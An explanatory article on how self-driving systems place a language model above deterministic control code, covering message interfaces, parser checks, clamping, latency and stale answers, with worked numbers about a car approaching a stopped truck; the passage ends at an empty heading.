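# Separating a language model's reasoning from the code that controls a vehicle

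## Why put a boundary between a language model and a vehicle's controls

Some self-driving vehicles keep two kinds of software in separate layers. The language-model layer is a large language model or a close relative, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text and often images, that interprets the scene and proposes what to do. The deterministic layer is conventional code that gives the same output for the same input within a bounded time. It decides what reaches the actuators, the devices that move the vehicle, such as the steering motor, the brakes and the drive motor. The layers communicate through an interface, a defined set of messages with rules for reading and rejecting them.

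A car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) on a two-lane street, and a delivery truck is stopped in its lane 60 m ahead with its hazard lights flashing. Braking comfortably at 3 m/s², the car needs 15² / (2 × 3) = 37.5 m to stop, so it can hold its speed for another 22.5 m, or 1.5 seconds, before it must begin to slow. Emergency braking at 8 m/s² needs about 14 m, so the car could wait about 3 seconds, but with no margin. Simple arithmetic is enough to work out when to brake. Designers want a language model for harder problems, such as judging whether the truck is waiting in a queue and will soon move, or has stopped to unload, in which case the car might pass it through the oncoming lane.

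### From the cameras to the wheels

Engineers usually build driving software as a chain of stages. *Control Strategies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) divides it into perception, planning and control, and splits planning into choosing a behavior and computing a motion. In the example, perception turns camera, lidar and radar data into a list of objects that contains a stationary truck 60 m ahead. Behavior planning predicts how the traffic will move and picks a maneuver, here stopping or passing. Motion planning turns the maneuver into a trajectory, a planned path with a speed at each point, usually for the next few seconds. Tracking control compares the car's actual position and speed with the trajectory and computes the steering and acceleration needed to correct any difference. The actuator electronics then drive the motors until the wheels reach the requested angle.

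The stages of vehicle control run faster from planning down to the motors. Perception in *Beyond Planning* (2026) normally runs 20 times a second, and the planner in *RAD-LAD* (2026) runs 10 times a second. *High-Speed Cornering Control and Real-Vehicle Deployment for Autonomous Electric Vehicles* (2024) ran the tracking controller of a full-size electric car 100 times a second, which the team found fast enough to catch rapid changes in the car's motion. On the research vehicle *ZeloS* (2025), the units that command the drive and steering motors run 1,000 times a second.

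| Step | What it hands on | Typical rate | Distance between updates at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Objects and lanes, with positions and speeds | 20 Hz | 0.75 m |
| Choice of maneuver | "Stop behind the truck" or "pass it" | 10 Hz | 1.5 m |
| Trajectory | Path with a speed at each point | 10 Hz | 1.5 m |
| Tracking control | Steering angle, acceleration | 100 Hz | 15 cm |
| Actuator electronics | Motor commands | 1,000 Hz | 1.5 cm |

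The lower levels of the control chain run on a timer, as in Baidu's open-source Apollo driving software, and have no information about the street. *Robust H∞ Position Controller for Steering Systems* (2024) explains that a steering controller receives its target, either an angle or a position of the steering rack, from the level above. The controller may also add its own limits. The one in *Data-Driven Steering Dynamics Modeling and Steering Angle Tracking Control for Self-Driving Vehicles*, which runs on a 2025 Nissan Leaf, restricts the size of its command and how quickly the command may change. Such limits keep the steering smooth but don't stop the car from steering into a truck, so any safeguard that takes the truck into account has to sit higher up the chain.

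### What the models produce, and why designers want one

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words turned into numbers. It predicts the next token, adds it to the text and repeats. The Gradient's *Car-GPT* explains this process for newcomers. A vision-language model (VLM) also accepts images but still answers in text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) also produces an action. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), lists the forms that action can take: a phrase such as "turn left," a row of waypoints, curves of speed and curvature over time, or values for steering, throttle and brake.

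In an early system, *GPT-Driver*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write a vehicle's trajectory as text. The prompt listed nearby objects under the heading "You are the brain of an autonomous vehicle." The model replied with its reasoning, a maneuver and six waypoints, one for every half second of the next three seconds. It wrote a coordinate of 23.17 m as three tokens, "23", "." and "17", so it generated the meters before the centimeters. This gave good precision on recorded drives, but one wrong token can move a waypoint by several meters.

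A language model may help a vehicle handle rare scenes. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), by the robotaxi company Waymo, describes a police officer directing traffic by hand at the site of a collision, where a vision-language model (VLM) supplies "hints" about what the officer means. An earlier Waymo post, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), gives the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead. The lanes beside it may measure as clear, but the car should still turn around or take another route. Engineers can't write a rule for every such scene, but a model with broad knowledge of the world may cope with many of them.

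Cui, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models for Autonomous Driving (LLM4AD)*, add that passengers can make vague requests ("I do not want my friends to wait for me") and that the model can explain its decisions in plain language. There is some reason to doubt these explanations, since *Commit2Drive* (2026) reports that a VLA's stated decision often disagrees with the trajectory it outputs in driving tests where its actions change what happens next.

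### Why not connect the model straight to the actuators

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token it could write next, and the surrounding software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same picture of the truck can therefore yield "wait" on one run and "pass" on another. Engineers can remove this randomness by always taking the most likely token, and some VLAs avoid it with a regression head, a final stage that calculates the output numbers directly. But randomness is often useful. *AnchorVLA* (2026) compared ways of generating the trajectory within one model and found that flow matching, which typically starts from random noise and refines it into a path, drove better than deterministic regression. Because sampling is a design choice, it is the weakest argument for separation. Removing it also wouldn't correct a model that misjudges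 the truck, which would then make the same mistake on every run.

Response time is harder to fix. The model writes one token after another, so a longer chain of reasoning delays the answer. *RAD-LAD* describes latency, the time from input to usable output, as proportional to the depth of reasoning, and says most earlier language-based planners run at speeds such as 2–3 Hz. Cui and colleagues wrote of delays lasting seconds. A model that spent two seconds reasoning about the delivery truck would answer half a second after comfortable braking should have begun.

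Newer designs have narrowed the gap. In *RAD-LAD*'s own planner, a special token always yields a valid trajectory in a single pass, and the model adds written reasoning only when time allows. The planner reaches 10 Hz with reasoning included, which is still a tenth of the rate of a tracking controller. Published speeds need careful reading because some, such as the latency figures in *AnchorVLA*, leave out the stage in which the model reasons in words. *Beyond Planning* tested how infrequent commands affect driving. When the car simply held the last command between updates, its driving score collapsed at 5 Hz. With a fast control path, which took under half a millisecond per cycle, the score hardly changed. This is a good reason to keep a fast loop underneath any slow model, though the result is little evidence of whether the model's proposals should be trusted.

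Trust in a vehicle's software depends on having a specification of what it should do. Katzourakis (2025), in *Systems Engineering for Autonomous Vehicles*, describes the usual method: engineers break a goal such as safety into smaller requirements, so that a vehicle that meets all of them also meets the goal. He calls this "more an art rather than a science," since nobody can think of every situation in advance. A conventional maneuver planner has the same problem. A brake controller mostly does not, because an engineer can specify how much deceleration must follow a command, and how soon. The problem is inherent in using a language model, because designers add one precisely to handle scenes that their rules don't cover. Without a complete specification, engineers cannot prove that the model behaves correctly, and test drives provide evidence mainly about scenes like those tested. Faster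 chips and repeatable output do not solve this problem, so it is the main reason for a boundary.

### Deterministic, hard-coded and verified

"Deterministic," "hard-coded" and "verified" describe different properties of software, though people often use the words as if the properties always occurred together. Software is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output. It is hard-coded if a person wrote its rules, rather than a training process finding them. It is verified if someone has shown, by proof or systematic testing, that it meets a stated requirement.

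None of these properties implies another. Hu and colleagues class LMDrive, a VLA that computes its output by regression, as deterministic, but its behavior comes from training data rather than hard-coded rules. A hand-written route search that tries random points until it finds a free path is hard-coded but not deterministic. Model-predictive control, in which a program repeatedly works out the best commands for the next few seconds, can be both, but *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) lists it among techniques that work well in practice and are difficult to verify.

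A system can be verified even if one part of it is unpredictable. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, the computer scientist Lui Sha imagines a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow one, bubble sort, that has been verified. The fast program may rearrange the items in a list but may not add, delete or alter any. A short routine checks whether the result is in order, and a timer limits the wait. If the fast program is late or wrong, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The whole system is provably correct whatever replaces the fast program, and Sha notes that the replacement could be a human.

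Verification also holds only if its assumptions do. If perception places the truck 10 m too far away, a verified braking rule will brake 10 m too late. *Lab2Car* (Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024) ran into a similar limit when it put conventional optimization underneath other planners. Collisions in simulation fell but could not reach zero, because the safety constraints relied on predictions of what other road users would do.

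### Where the idea came from

Roboticists first separated slow thinking from fast control because plans arrived too late. Gat (1998) recounts in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that until about 1985, most researchers built robots that sensed, planned and then acted. The world could change while the planner was working, so the finished plan no longer fitted. If the robot took a wrong turn, a researcher could end up chasing it to press its emergency stop. Around 1990, at least three groups, working more or less independently, arrived at the same solution. A controller ran feedback loops in bounded time, a sequencer chose which loop to run, and a "deliberator" did the slow computing. The robot could change behavior several times before the deliberator returned an answer. Gat placed no constraints on the algorithms inside the deliberator, so a language model would fit there without changing the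 design.

That arrangement did not deal with a planner that answers promptly but wrongly. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) addresses unreliable complex software with the Simplex architecture, which Crenshaw (2008) describes as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sha gives existing examples from aviation, where autopilots certified to Level A, the highest level of software assurance, take steering commands from flight guidance software too complex to certify above Level C. It may be impossible to check that a guidance command is correct, as one can with a sorted list, but the system can still carry it out safely if the aircraft will remain within its margin of stability.

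The unverified part could be almost anything. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) mentions human pilots and neural networks, and *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies the pattern to systems with learned components. Language models became another possibility in 2023. The Gradient dates the first wave of papers on them in self-driving cars to the middle of that year, and *GPT-Driver* followed in October. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (2026) uses the same task and data as *GPT-Driver*, but replaces GPT-3.5 with the openly available Qwen3 models and trains a small model from a large one.

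### How much authority the model gets

At one end of the range, the model has almost no influence on the driving. According to Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026), the Gemini assistant in Waymo's newest robotaxis works "entirely independently" of the driving system. However, Leggett's *Waymo to add Gemini AI assistant to robotaxi* (2026) reports that a passenger can use the assistant to request a pullover. A model with slightly more influence acts as an adviser. It might report that the truck appears to be unloading, and the planner would weigh that report with its other inputs.

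A model can also choose from a fixed set of replies. In a simulation by Katzourakis, Google's Gemini received a description of the scene every half second and had to return one of seven replies, each pairing an acceleration with an instruction on whether to nudge sideways. Conventional code steered the car, and the simulation advanced in 10-millisecond steps. The car coped with two jaywalking pedestrians. But the description already stated, for example, that a pedestrian was within soft braking distance, so the model had little to do beyond matching a sentence to a rule.

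Designers give the model more control when they let it write the trajectory and have another component check or correct it before the car drives it. *Lab2Car* does this for planners of any kind. It takes a rough sketch of a path and searches for a drivable trajectory that keeps the sketch's intention while avoiding obstacles, though Heim and colleagues tried it on smaller learned planners and classical ones, not on a language model. In the delivery truck example, the model would draw the path around the truck and the checker would look for oncoming cars. The model has the most control when it is a VLA that outputs steering, throttle and brake values itself. If it outputs full throttle toward the truck, only the physical limits of the hardware restrict what the car does.

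Researchers' labels are not enough to classify a design. "Dual-system" models pair a slow VLM with a fast planner, but the planner may also be a neural network. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) describes the fast half of DriveVLM, a well-known example, as a learned vision-action model, whereas Hu and colleagues call it a classical planner. The system of Cui and colleagues is even harder to classify. Its language model writes a short program that the vehicle runs, and how much control the model has depends on which driving functions the engineers allow the program to call.

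## What the language model is allowed to ask for

One kind of interface is a set of functions that engineers let the model call, as in the system of Cui and colleagues. Engineers usually describe the permitted messages in a schema, a list of fields with the values each may take. They often ask the model to reply in JSON, a text format made of named fields. A parser, a short piece of conventional code, then checks each reply against the schema. The parser can check whether a reply has the right form, but not whether it is appropriate for the situation on the road.

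Interfaces differ in how much they let the model express. The table lists five kinds of message, from least to most freedom, with an example of each for the car approaching the stopped truck.

| Kind of message | Sample | What a parser can check | Errors that still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice from a fixed list | `{"action": "pass_left"}` | The action is on the list | Passing a truck that is only queuing |
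| Bounded parameters | `{"max_speed": 5, "side_margin": 1.0}` | Names, types and ranges | Values that are acceptable singly but bad together |
| Script | `slow_to(5); when oncoming_gap > 150: pass_left()` | Grammar, function names, number of steps | A condition that is too lax or never comes true |
| Formal constraint | `G(cross → clear)` | Grammar and known symbols | A formula that means something other than intended |
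| Trajectory (time, meters ahead, meters left) | `[[0.5, 7.1, 0.0], [1.0, 13.5, 0.2], …]` | Number of points, order of times | A smooth path into an oncoming car |

### The controller underneath

Many designs pass the language model's request to a controller that uses model-predictive control (MPC). The controller uses equations for how the vehicle moves to predict the next few seconds under different commands, and searches for the sequence of commands that best meets its objective without breaking any constraints. It carries out only the first command, measures where the vehicle ended up and repeats the calculation, so it keeps correcting its prediction errors.

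"Cheapest" refers to a sum of penalties. Baumann, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models*, add up roughly this cost over the predicted steps:

`qn·n² + qv·(v − v_ref)² + qalpha·φ² + penalties for abrupt commands`

Here n is the distance from the intended path, v is the speed, v_ref is the target speed, φ is the error in heading, and the q values are weights. With the default weights, 20 for distance and 10 for speed, being 1 m off the path adds as much to the cost as being 1.4 m/s off the target speed. The constraints are limits on speed, steering, acceleration and position that the controller may not break to lower the cost. A language model can influence MPC by changing the path, the weights or the constraints, and changes to the constraints are the most dangerous.

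### Choosing from a list

In *Pedestrian-Aware LLM-Driven Behavioral Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the model names one tactical action, and a motion planner carries it out for a set number of simulation steps. In *Patronus* (Pal, 2026), the model's options depend on the scene. Conventional code generates up to six paths (keep the lane, nudge left or right, change lanes left or right, stop) and blocks any path other than stopping that comes too close to an obstacle. The model chooses from the remaining paths, but the prompt also lists each blocked path and the obstacle responsible.

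In *Bridging Large-Model Reasoning and Real-Time Control via Agentic Fast-Slow Planning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) let a language model in the cloud send a short sequence of directives, such as RIGHT, KEEP, LEFT, and a driving style that sets the speed. The model bases these on a list of objects, with distances and angles, that a smaller vision-language model in the car produces from the camera image. The path comes from A*, a standard grid search that always extends the route with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated cost to the goal. A step that carries out the current directive lowers the cost, one that postpones it raises the cost slightly, and one that contradicts it raises the cost a lot. Model predictive control (MPC) then steers the car along the path.

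Chen and colleagues chose costs rather than fixed rules so that the search could recover from a bad directive. However, their planner accepts a path only if it completes every directive in the sequence, so the planner can postpone a mistaken LEFT but cannot ignore it.

Chen and colleagues tested the design in the CARLA driving simulator, where a car with a target speed of 4.2 m/s had to get past seven obstacles. It drove ten times on each of three versions of the map. On average, it finished about 12% sooner than a car using MPC alone, and its largest sideways deviation was about 45% smaller. Compared with A* and MPC without the language model, the improvements were 11% and 35%. The averages include only successful runs, so they don't show how often a directive caused a failure, and Chen and colleagues leave verifying directives to future work. The low speed also made the test easier, because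 a car travelling at 4.2 m/s can brake comfortably to a stop in 3 m.

A language model that can report only a few labels can still strongly affect how a car drives. In *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model labels only the road surface (dry, wet or snow), the weather, the time of day and the artificial lighting. It reports labels because language models judge categories more reliably than precise numbers. Conventional code converts the labels into estimates of grip and visibility, which determine how hard the MPC controller may brake and steer and how much distance it keeps. The car completed every trial in CARLA. But if the model labels a snowy road "dry", the reply still passes every format check, and the controller overestimates the tires' grip. It might calculate a stopping distance of 14 m behind the truck when the car actually needs nearly 40 m.

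### Setting numbers

*LanguageMPC* (2023) was an early design in which a language model adjusts a controller's parameters. Baumann and colleagues did this with models small enough to run on the vehicle, a 1:10-scale racing car. The model receives about two seconds of positions and speeds, along with a request such as "Drive normally!", and judges whether the car is complying. If not, it writes an instruction in plain words, and a second prompt is used to get MPC settings that would carry it out. After one crash into a wall, the reply limited the speed to between −2 and −1 m/s, and the car backed away.

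The team tested the judging step on 1,600 pairs of car states and commands. The better of two compressed onboard models was right 87% of the time, compared with 92% for GPT-4o in the cloud. In simulation, the model's settings reduced the error in following a requested speed from 1.6 to 0.2 m/s and the deviation from the centerline from 0.7 to 0.43 m, but driving became no smoother. The baseline controller kept its default settings and never received the request, so the results show that the model can turn a request into suitable settings, but they don't show that the car became safer. The model took 5.5 seconds to reply on the car's computer. *RobotxR1* (2025) later trained small models for a scaled racing car by reinforcement learning, rewarding them in simulation for behaving as requested.

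Baumann and colleagues let the language model change the MPC controller's constraints, although they argue that the controller keeps the car safe because it respects them. The safety margin at the edge of the track can be anything from 0 to 1 m, so a reply that removes it is valid. The minimum speed can be as high as 5 m/s, which would rule out stopping. In the published list of settings, the speed weight has a range of 0 to 2 but a default of 10, so a parser that enforced the range would reject the default.

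Range checks also miss bad combinations. A minimum speed of 5 m/s and a maximum of −1 m/s are each within range, but no speed satisfies both. Baumann and colleagues address this with a hint in the prompt that the maximum should always be higher than the minimum. In two of the replies they published, the model set them equal anyway. A line of code comparing the two numbers would be more reliable.

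Some numbers should not come from the model. *Speed in the Blind Spot* (Flohr, 2026) tested vision-language models on recorded street scenes and found that their estimates of other vehicles' speeds were still weak after fine-tuning. The models also learned to propose better future speeds for their own car, but most of that improvement remained when Flohr shuffled the video frames, which suggests that they made little use of motion. To decide whether there is time to pass the truck, the car should use its own radar or lidar to measure an oncoming vehicle's speed.

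### Writing a script

A script can include conditions, so the model does not have to reply again each time the traffic changes. In *Open-Ended Instruction Realization with LLM-Enabled Multi-Planner Scheduling in Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2026) use scripts to carry out loosely worded requests from passengers, such as "I feel unsafe." The model reads the request and a written description of the traffic, then composes a script from five behaviors: keep the lane, change left, change right, accelerate and brake. Each behavior has its own MPC planner. The script also sets triggers, which are conditions that conventional software monitors. For example, a trigger might switch the vehicle from braking to a lane change when the gap exceeds 20 m.

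Liu and colleagues tested the design on 1,050 requests in nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded city driving. About 70% of the requests involved risky sideways maneuvers such as overtaking or pulling over.

| Design | Requests carried out | Scenarios without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes one script | 84% | 99% |
| Model picks a planner every second | 51% | 92% |
| Model rewrites the goal of a learned planner | 28% | 82% |

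All three designs used the same language model. When Liu and colleagues delayed the model's answers, the script design carried out fewer requests, but its safety scores stayed stable.

They credit this safety to the planners, since every action comes from a planner with safety constraints. But when the acceleration planner drove alone in another of their tests, only 57% of scenarios ended without a collision. A planner that is safe in one situation may be unsafe in another, so safety depends partly on the schedule the model writes.

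A parser can't detect a trigger that is grammatically valid but has the wrong number. A script for passing the truck would still parse if it required a gap of 20 m instead of 150 m. A 20 m gap may be enough to merge ahead of a slower car, but if the car spends 40 m in the oncoming lane at 8 m/s to pass the truck, the maneuver takes 5 seconds, during which an oncoming car at 15 m/s covers 75 m. The gap must therefore be at least 115 m, before any margin.

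Engineers can also limit how a script moves the car. When the car in Pal's design is stuck, the model may send a script of up to ten commands, such as creeping forward or moving sideways. Conventional code carries them out at 1.5 m/s, keeps the car within 4.5 m of its route and can still apply the emergency brake.

### Stating a rule in logic

A formal constraint states a rule that the plan must obey without specifying the plan. Linear temporal logic, a common language for such rules, adds time to "and", "or" and "not". G means "at every moment", and "a U b" means that a must hold until b becomes true. For the truck, `G(cross → clear)` requires the oncoming lane to be clear whenever the car is across the center line. The formula `¬cross U clear` looks similar, but forbids crossing only until the lane is first clear. If a van appeared a second later, the car would still be allowed to pull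 out. Both formulas are well formed, so a parser would accept either.

In *SafePilot* (Xu, Liu and Kong, 2026), a user writes the rules in ordinary language, the language model translates them into formulas, and a human expert reviews the formulas. The model then writes a complete plan, which standard verification tools check against the approved formulas. If the plan breaks a rule, the system sends the model a list of the steps that failed, with the reasons, and requests a new plan. In one example, a driver had to visit cities C and D before G, which the model translated as `G(¬g U (c ∧ d))`. Its first route skipped D, but its second, written after it received the broken rule, was correct. The formula works only if c and d mean that the driver has visited C and D. If they meant that the driver is in those cities now, no route could satisfy the formula, because the driver is never in two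 cities at once.

The tests used 50 block-stacking puzzles and 50 route puzzles like this one. The system solved more of them when it gave the model a reason for asking again than when it asked again without one, and a single attempt almost never solved the larger block puzzles. The success rate still fell as the puzzles grew. The system guarantees that any plan it returns satisfies the formulas, but it may return no plan. It allowed up to 20 attempts in the block puzzles, far too many for a car with 1.5 seconds left before it must slow down. The method is better suited to choosing a route or setting rules before a trip.

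### Drawing the whole path

A trajectory gives the model the most freedom and leaves the parser the least to check. Code can count the points and confirm that the times increase, and a separate check can test whether the car could physically follow the path. The points don't show why the model chose that path. Many VLAs also write an explanation, but it often disagrees with the path, so a sensible explanation is poor evidence that the path is safe. According to *Commit2Drive*, guaranteed limits mostly come from rule-based code outside the model.

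### Rules for handling a reply

The safest way to handle an unfamiliar message is to reject all of it. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026), a design for general software agents, rejects any reply with an extra field and rejects overlong replies instead of truncating them. The model may repair its reply once, and if the repair also fails, the system stops before taking any action. Rejection works best when an alternative is ready. In *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (2026), the software replaces an invalid reply with an action that a smaller prediction model has already proposed.

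A more lenient parser keeps the parts it recognizes. *Measuring Bounded Autonomy for an LLM Decomposition Planner* (2026), which concerns mobile phone networks, drops unapproved items from a plan and uses the rest. This is reasonable when the items are independent, but it could be dangerous in a driving script. If the parser removes an unfamiliar condition from "pass left when the worker waves", the remaining command is to pass left without waiting for the wave.

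Code should limit the numbers a model can request, for example by clamping them, which means replacing any value outside the allowed range with the nearest value inside it. In *Sustained Heterogeneity* (2026), a study of simulated traffic, the prompt instructs each language-model driver never to hit the car ahead. Ordinary code enforces this by clamping every requested speed change to one that avoids a collision. Clamping can hide mistakes, however. Suppose the correct request is 18 km/h, which is 5 m/s, but the model writes "18" in a field measured in m/s. If the maximum is 15 m/s, clamping would allow the vehicle to drive at 15 m/s instead of 5 m/s. A parser should therefore clamp values that are slightly out of range and reject those that are far outside it.

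Pal adds a rule that the car drives at the lower of the model's speed and the planner's. If the planner allows 15 m/s, a request for 5 slows the car to 5, but a request for 20 leaves it at 15. Even a request for emergency acceleration cannot raise the speed above the planner's limit. The rule makes sense because slowing down unnecessarily usually does less harm than speeding up without justification, though stopping for no reason on a fast road can still cause a rear-end collision. If the model's choice is blocked or unreadable, Pal's software uses the first unblocked path on its list, which normally keeps the car in its lane, and stops the car if no path is available.

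### Three replies about the same truck

Suppose the car's interface has two fields: an action (`keep_lane`, `stop_behind` or `pass_left`) and a maximum speed from 0 to 15 m/s. The planner is already preparing to stop behind the truck.

The model might reply `{"action": "go around it", "max_speed": "slow"}`. A person would understand this, but the action is not on the list and "slow" is not a number. The parser rejects the message, so the car stops behind the truck, as it would have without a language model, and the passengers lose some time.

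In a better reply, the model detects that the driver is unloading boxes and outputs `{"action": "pass_left", "max_speed": 5}`. Designers want this kind of judgment from the model. The parser accepts the reply, the car slows to 5 m/s, and the planner searches for a safe path through the oncoming lane.

Suppose the truck is the last vehicle in a queue at roadworks and is flashing its hazard lights to warn traffic behind. The model mistakes this for a delivery stop and sends the same reply. The parser has to accept it because the two messages are identical. If the oncoming lane is empty, a check for oncoming cars will pass too, and the car may end up beside the queue, on the wrong side of the road, with no space to return to. At 5 m/s it can at least stop within about 4 m. To prevent this, the system needs information that is not in the message, such as whether its sensors can confirm a free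 space beyond the truck.

### What a narrow vocabulary costs

A short list of actions is easy to check, but it may have no option that matches the model's interpretation of a scene. Suppose the truck driver gestures for the car to back up so that he can lower a ramp. The model may interpret the gesture correctly, but none of the three actions above is a request to reverse. *RAD-LAD* similarly objects that designs in which the model only advises a separate planner prevent "true language-guided improvisation." Pal's system also loses information, because it discards the trajectory that is its model's main output and because its parser missed correct answers in unexpected wording. Pal plans to add the trajectory to the list as one more option, subject to the same checks as the others.

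Combining simple actions recovers some of the lost freedom. Liu and colleagues point out that a few planners, triggers and orderings can cover many requests, and that each new planner multiplies the possibilities. But they list as a limitation that a script can react only to events for which engineers have written a trigger.

Their results also come closest to directly testing the trade-off. Writing a script gave the model more freedom than picking a planner every second, and the car carried out more requests and had fewer collisions. Liu and colleagues attribute part of the difference to incoherence in the model that chose every second, which sometimes ignored its earlier actions and made redundant lane changes. Rewriting a learned planner's goal did worse than either, but that design also replaced the MPC planners, so the extra freedom may not be the cause. A narrower vocabulary makes each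 message easier to check but does not necessarily make the driving safer.

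## Running a slow model above a fast control loop

A reply can pass every parser check and still be useless because the scene has changed by the time it arrives. Designers handle this by running the two layers asynchronously. The control loop runs on a timer and never waits for the model, whose answers arrive whenever they are ready.

Pal's design places a slow language model above a control loop that runs 20 times a second. The model chooses among paths that conventional code has already screened.

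1. When a request is due and the model is idle, the loop saves a snapshot of the camera images, the car's recent positions and the prompt.
2. A background thread runs the model on that snapshot.
3. Until the model finishes, each pass of the loop reuses the last completed answer, along with fresh measurements of the surroundings.
4. When the new answer arrives, the software accepts it in place of the old one or discards it.

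Pal's software does only part of the last step, because it doesn't check how old an answer is. It can also match an answer to the wrong request. When the car is stuck and requests an escape plan, the software may use an ordinary driving answer from before the request. Storing the snapshot's time and the request's ID with every answer would let the code catch both errors.

### How far the car travels in the meantime

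At 15 m/s, the car travels 1.5 m during each tenth of a second of delay. The table is calculated for a car that holds its speed after detecting the truck 60 m ahead.

| Delay | Distance covered | Distance left to the truck |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ms (one control step) | 0.75 m | 59 m |
| 175 ms | 2.6 m | 57 m |
| 0.8 s | 12 m | 48 m |
| 3.07 s | 46 m | 14 m |
| 10.9 s | 164 m | None (it reaches the truck after 4 s) |

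After about 3.1 s, the car has only its emergency braking distance left. The deterministic layer therefore can't just repeat the model's last answer, which was probably to keep the lane at 15 m/s because the street was clear. The layer itself has to measure the distance to the truck and start braking after 1.5 s, whether or not the model has replied.

If the control loop can stop the car safely without waiting for the model, a late answer causes a delay rather than a crash, and the model can be much slower when the car is stationary than when it is moving. Suppose the model's answer is to pass a stopped truck at 5 m/s. If the answer arrives after 175 ms, the car has plenty of room to slow down and pull out. After 3.07 s, the car has already braked to about 10 m/s and is 18 m from the truck. Slowing to 5 m/s takes most of that distance, so the car would probably have to stop before pulling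 out. After 10.9 s, the car has been standing behind the truck for more than four seconds, but the answer may still be useful if the driver is still unloading.

A trajectory goes out of date sooner than a judgment about the truck. Pal's model, NVIDIA's 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo 1.5, outputs a trajectory covering the next 6.4 s. On a desktop graphics card, each call took between 8.4 and 24 s, with a median of 10.9 s, so on a real road those 6.4 s would have passed before the trajectory arrived. Pal's simulator ran at about half real speed, which reduced the median delay to about 5 s of simulated driving.

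### Deciding when an answer is too old

A fixed age limit is simple, but three seconds may be harmless on an empty road and far too long beside a pedestrian. Pal proposes a limit that depends on the surrounding traffic, though the current software does not include it. For each road user, the code would calculate the earliest time at which that road user could reach the car:

`t = (−v + √(v² + 2ad)) / a`

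Here d is the distance at the snapshot, v is the speed at which the gap is closing, and a is the greatest acceleration the road user might add. The formula comes from setting the distance covered under constant acceleration, `vt + ½at²`, equal to d and solving for t. The code takes the smallest t among all road users and subtracts the model's latency. If the result is zero or less when the answer arrives, the code discards the answer.

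For a vehicle 30 m away that is closing at 5 m/s and could accelerate at 3 m/s², t is (√(25 + 180) − 5) / 3, or about 3.1 s. An answer that took 175 ms remains valid for about 2.9 s. One that took 10.9 s is nearly 8 s too late, so the code must discard it.

The rule is a good minimum, but it doesn't ensure that the car has time to act. If the car is moving at a steady 15 m/s toward a stationary truck 60 m ahead, a is zero and t is 60 / 15 = 4 s. An answer that took 3.5 s would satisfy the rule, but by then the car might be 7.5 m from the truck and unable to stop. Engineers would also need to subtract the time required for the maneuver from t.

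Some answers also become outdated before another road user could reach the car. If the car and an oncoming vehicle are both travelling at 15 m/s, the gap between them shrinks by 30 m every second. After about 1.2 s, a 150 m gap would fall below the 115 m needed to pass the truck in the earlier example. A police officer can change a signal from "go" to "stop" without moving closer, a change the formula would not account for.

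In a crowded street, where designers might most want the model's help, the rule would discard almost everything a slow model produced. For a pedestrian standing 2 m away who could accelerate at 2 m/s², the limit is only 1.4 s. This favors asking the model about things that change slowly, such as whether the truck is unloading, and using live measurements for the size of the gap.

### Choosing a future in advance

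Another approach is to ask the model early and attach conditions to its answer. *Steins; Gate Drive* (Qiu and Schotten, 2026) does this for highway driving. For each action open to the car, such as slowing down or changing lanes, conventional code calculates several ways the next few seconds might go. Traffic may behave normally, a nearby driver may brake or cut in, or the car may meet a hazard such as a blocked lane. The language model selects one of these futures.

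The selection comes with an expiry time, a fallback action and two kinds of condition. Validity conditions must remain true, for example that the gap ahead is at least 12 m. Abort conditions end the plan as soon as they become true, for example when the car is less than two seconds from a collision at current speeds. Code checks the conditions at every step and measures how far the traffic has drifted from the forecast. If the plan fails any check, it switches to the fallback action and requests a new selection.

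Qiu and Schotten varied how long the car could reuse a selection. They used GPT-5.4 mini and calculated an "effective lag", the time taken by the model calls minus the reuse period. Adding the reuse period back gives the call time in the last row.

| Reuse period | 1 s | 2 s | 4 s | 8 s | 12 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective lag | +3.07 s | +1.97 s | −0.01 s | −3.98 s | −7.79 s |
| Average speed | 73.4 km/h | 70.2 km/h | 68.7 km/h | 67.1 km/h | 50.0 km/h |
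| Call time | 4.07 s | 3.97 s | 3.99 s | 4.02 s | 4.21 s |

The calls took about four seconds in every setting. The lag fell because the formula subtracts a longer reuse period, so a negative lag doesn't show that the car reacted sooner. The speeds are more informative. When the car kept each choice for four seconds, or about 76 m at its average speed, it drove only 6% slower than in the one-second setting. At 12 seconds it drove much more slowly, which Qiu and Schotten attribute to outdated choices.

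No setting produced a collision, but each setting had only ten drives of 20 one-second steps. With ten successes in ten drives, the true success rate could still be as low as 72%. Cars that got a new action from a model at every step, with no stored plan, also avoided collisions. Qiu and Schotten do not claim that their design is safer.

The main version also uses a second language-model call to apply the stored plan, so its fast layer is not fully deterministic. A variant that applied the plan with code alone had no collisions with three of the five models tested. With Qwen3-235B, one drive in ten ended in a collision, and with the small Llama-3.2-3B, the car completed no drives. The model also writes the conditions, so the parser would accept an unsafe minimum gap, such as 1 m, just as it would accept a bad trigger in a script.

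### Deciding when to ask

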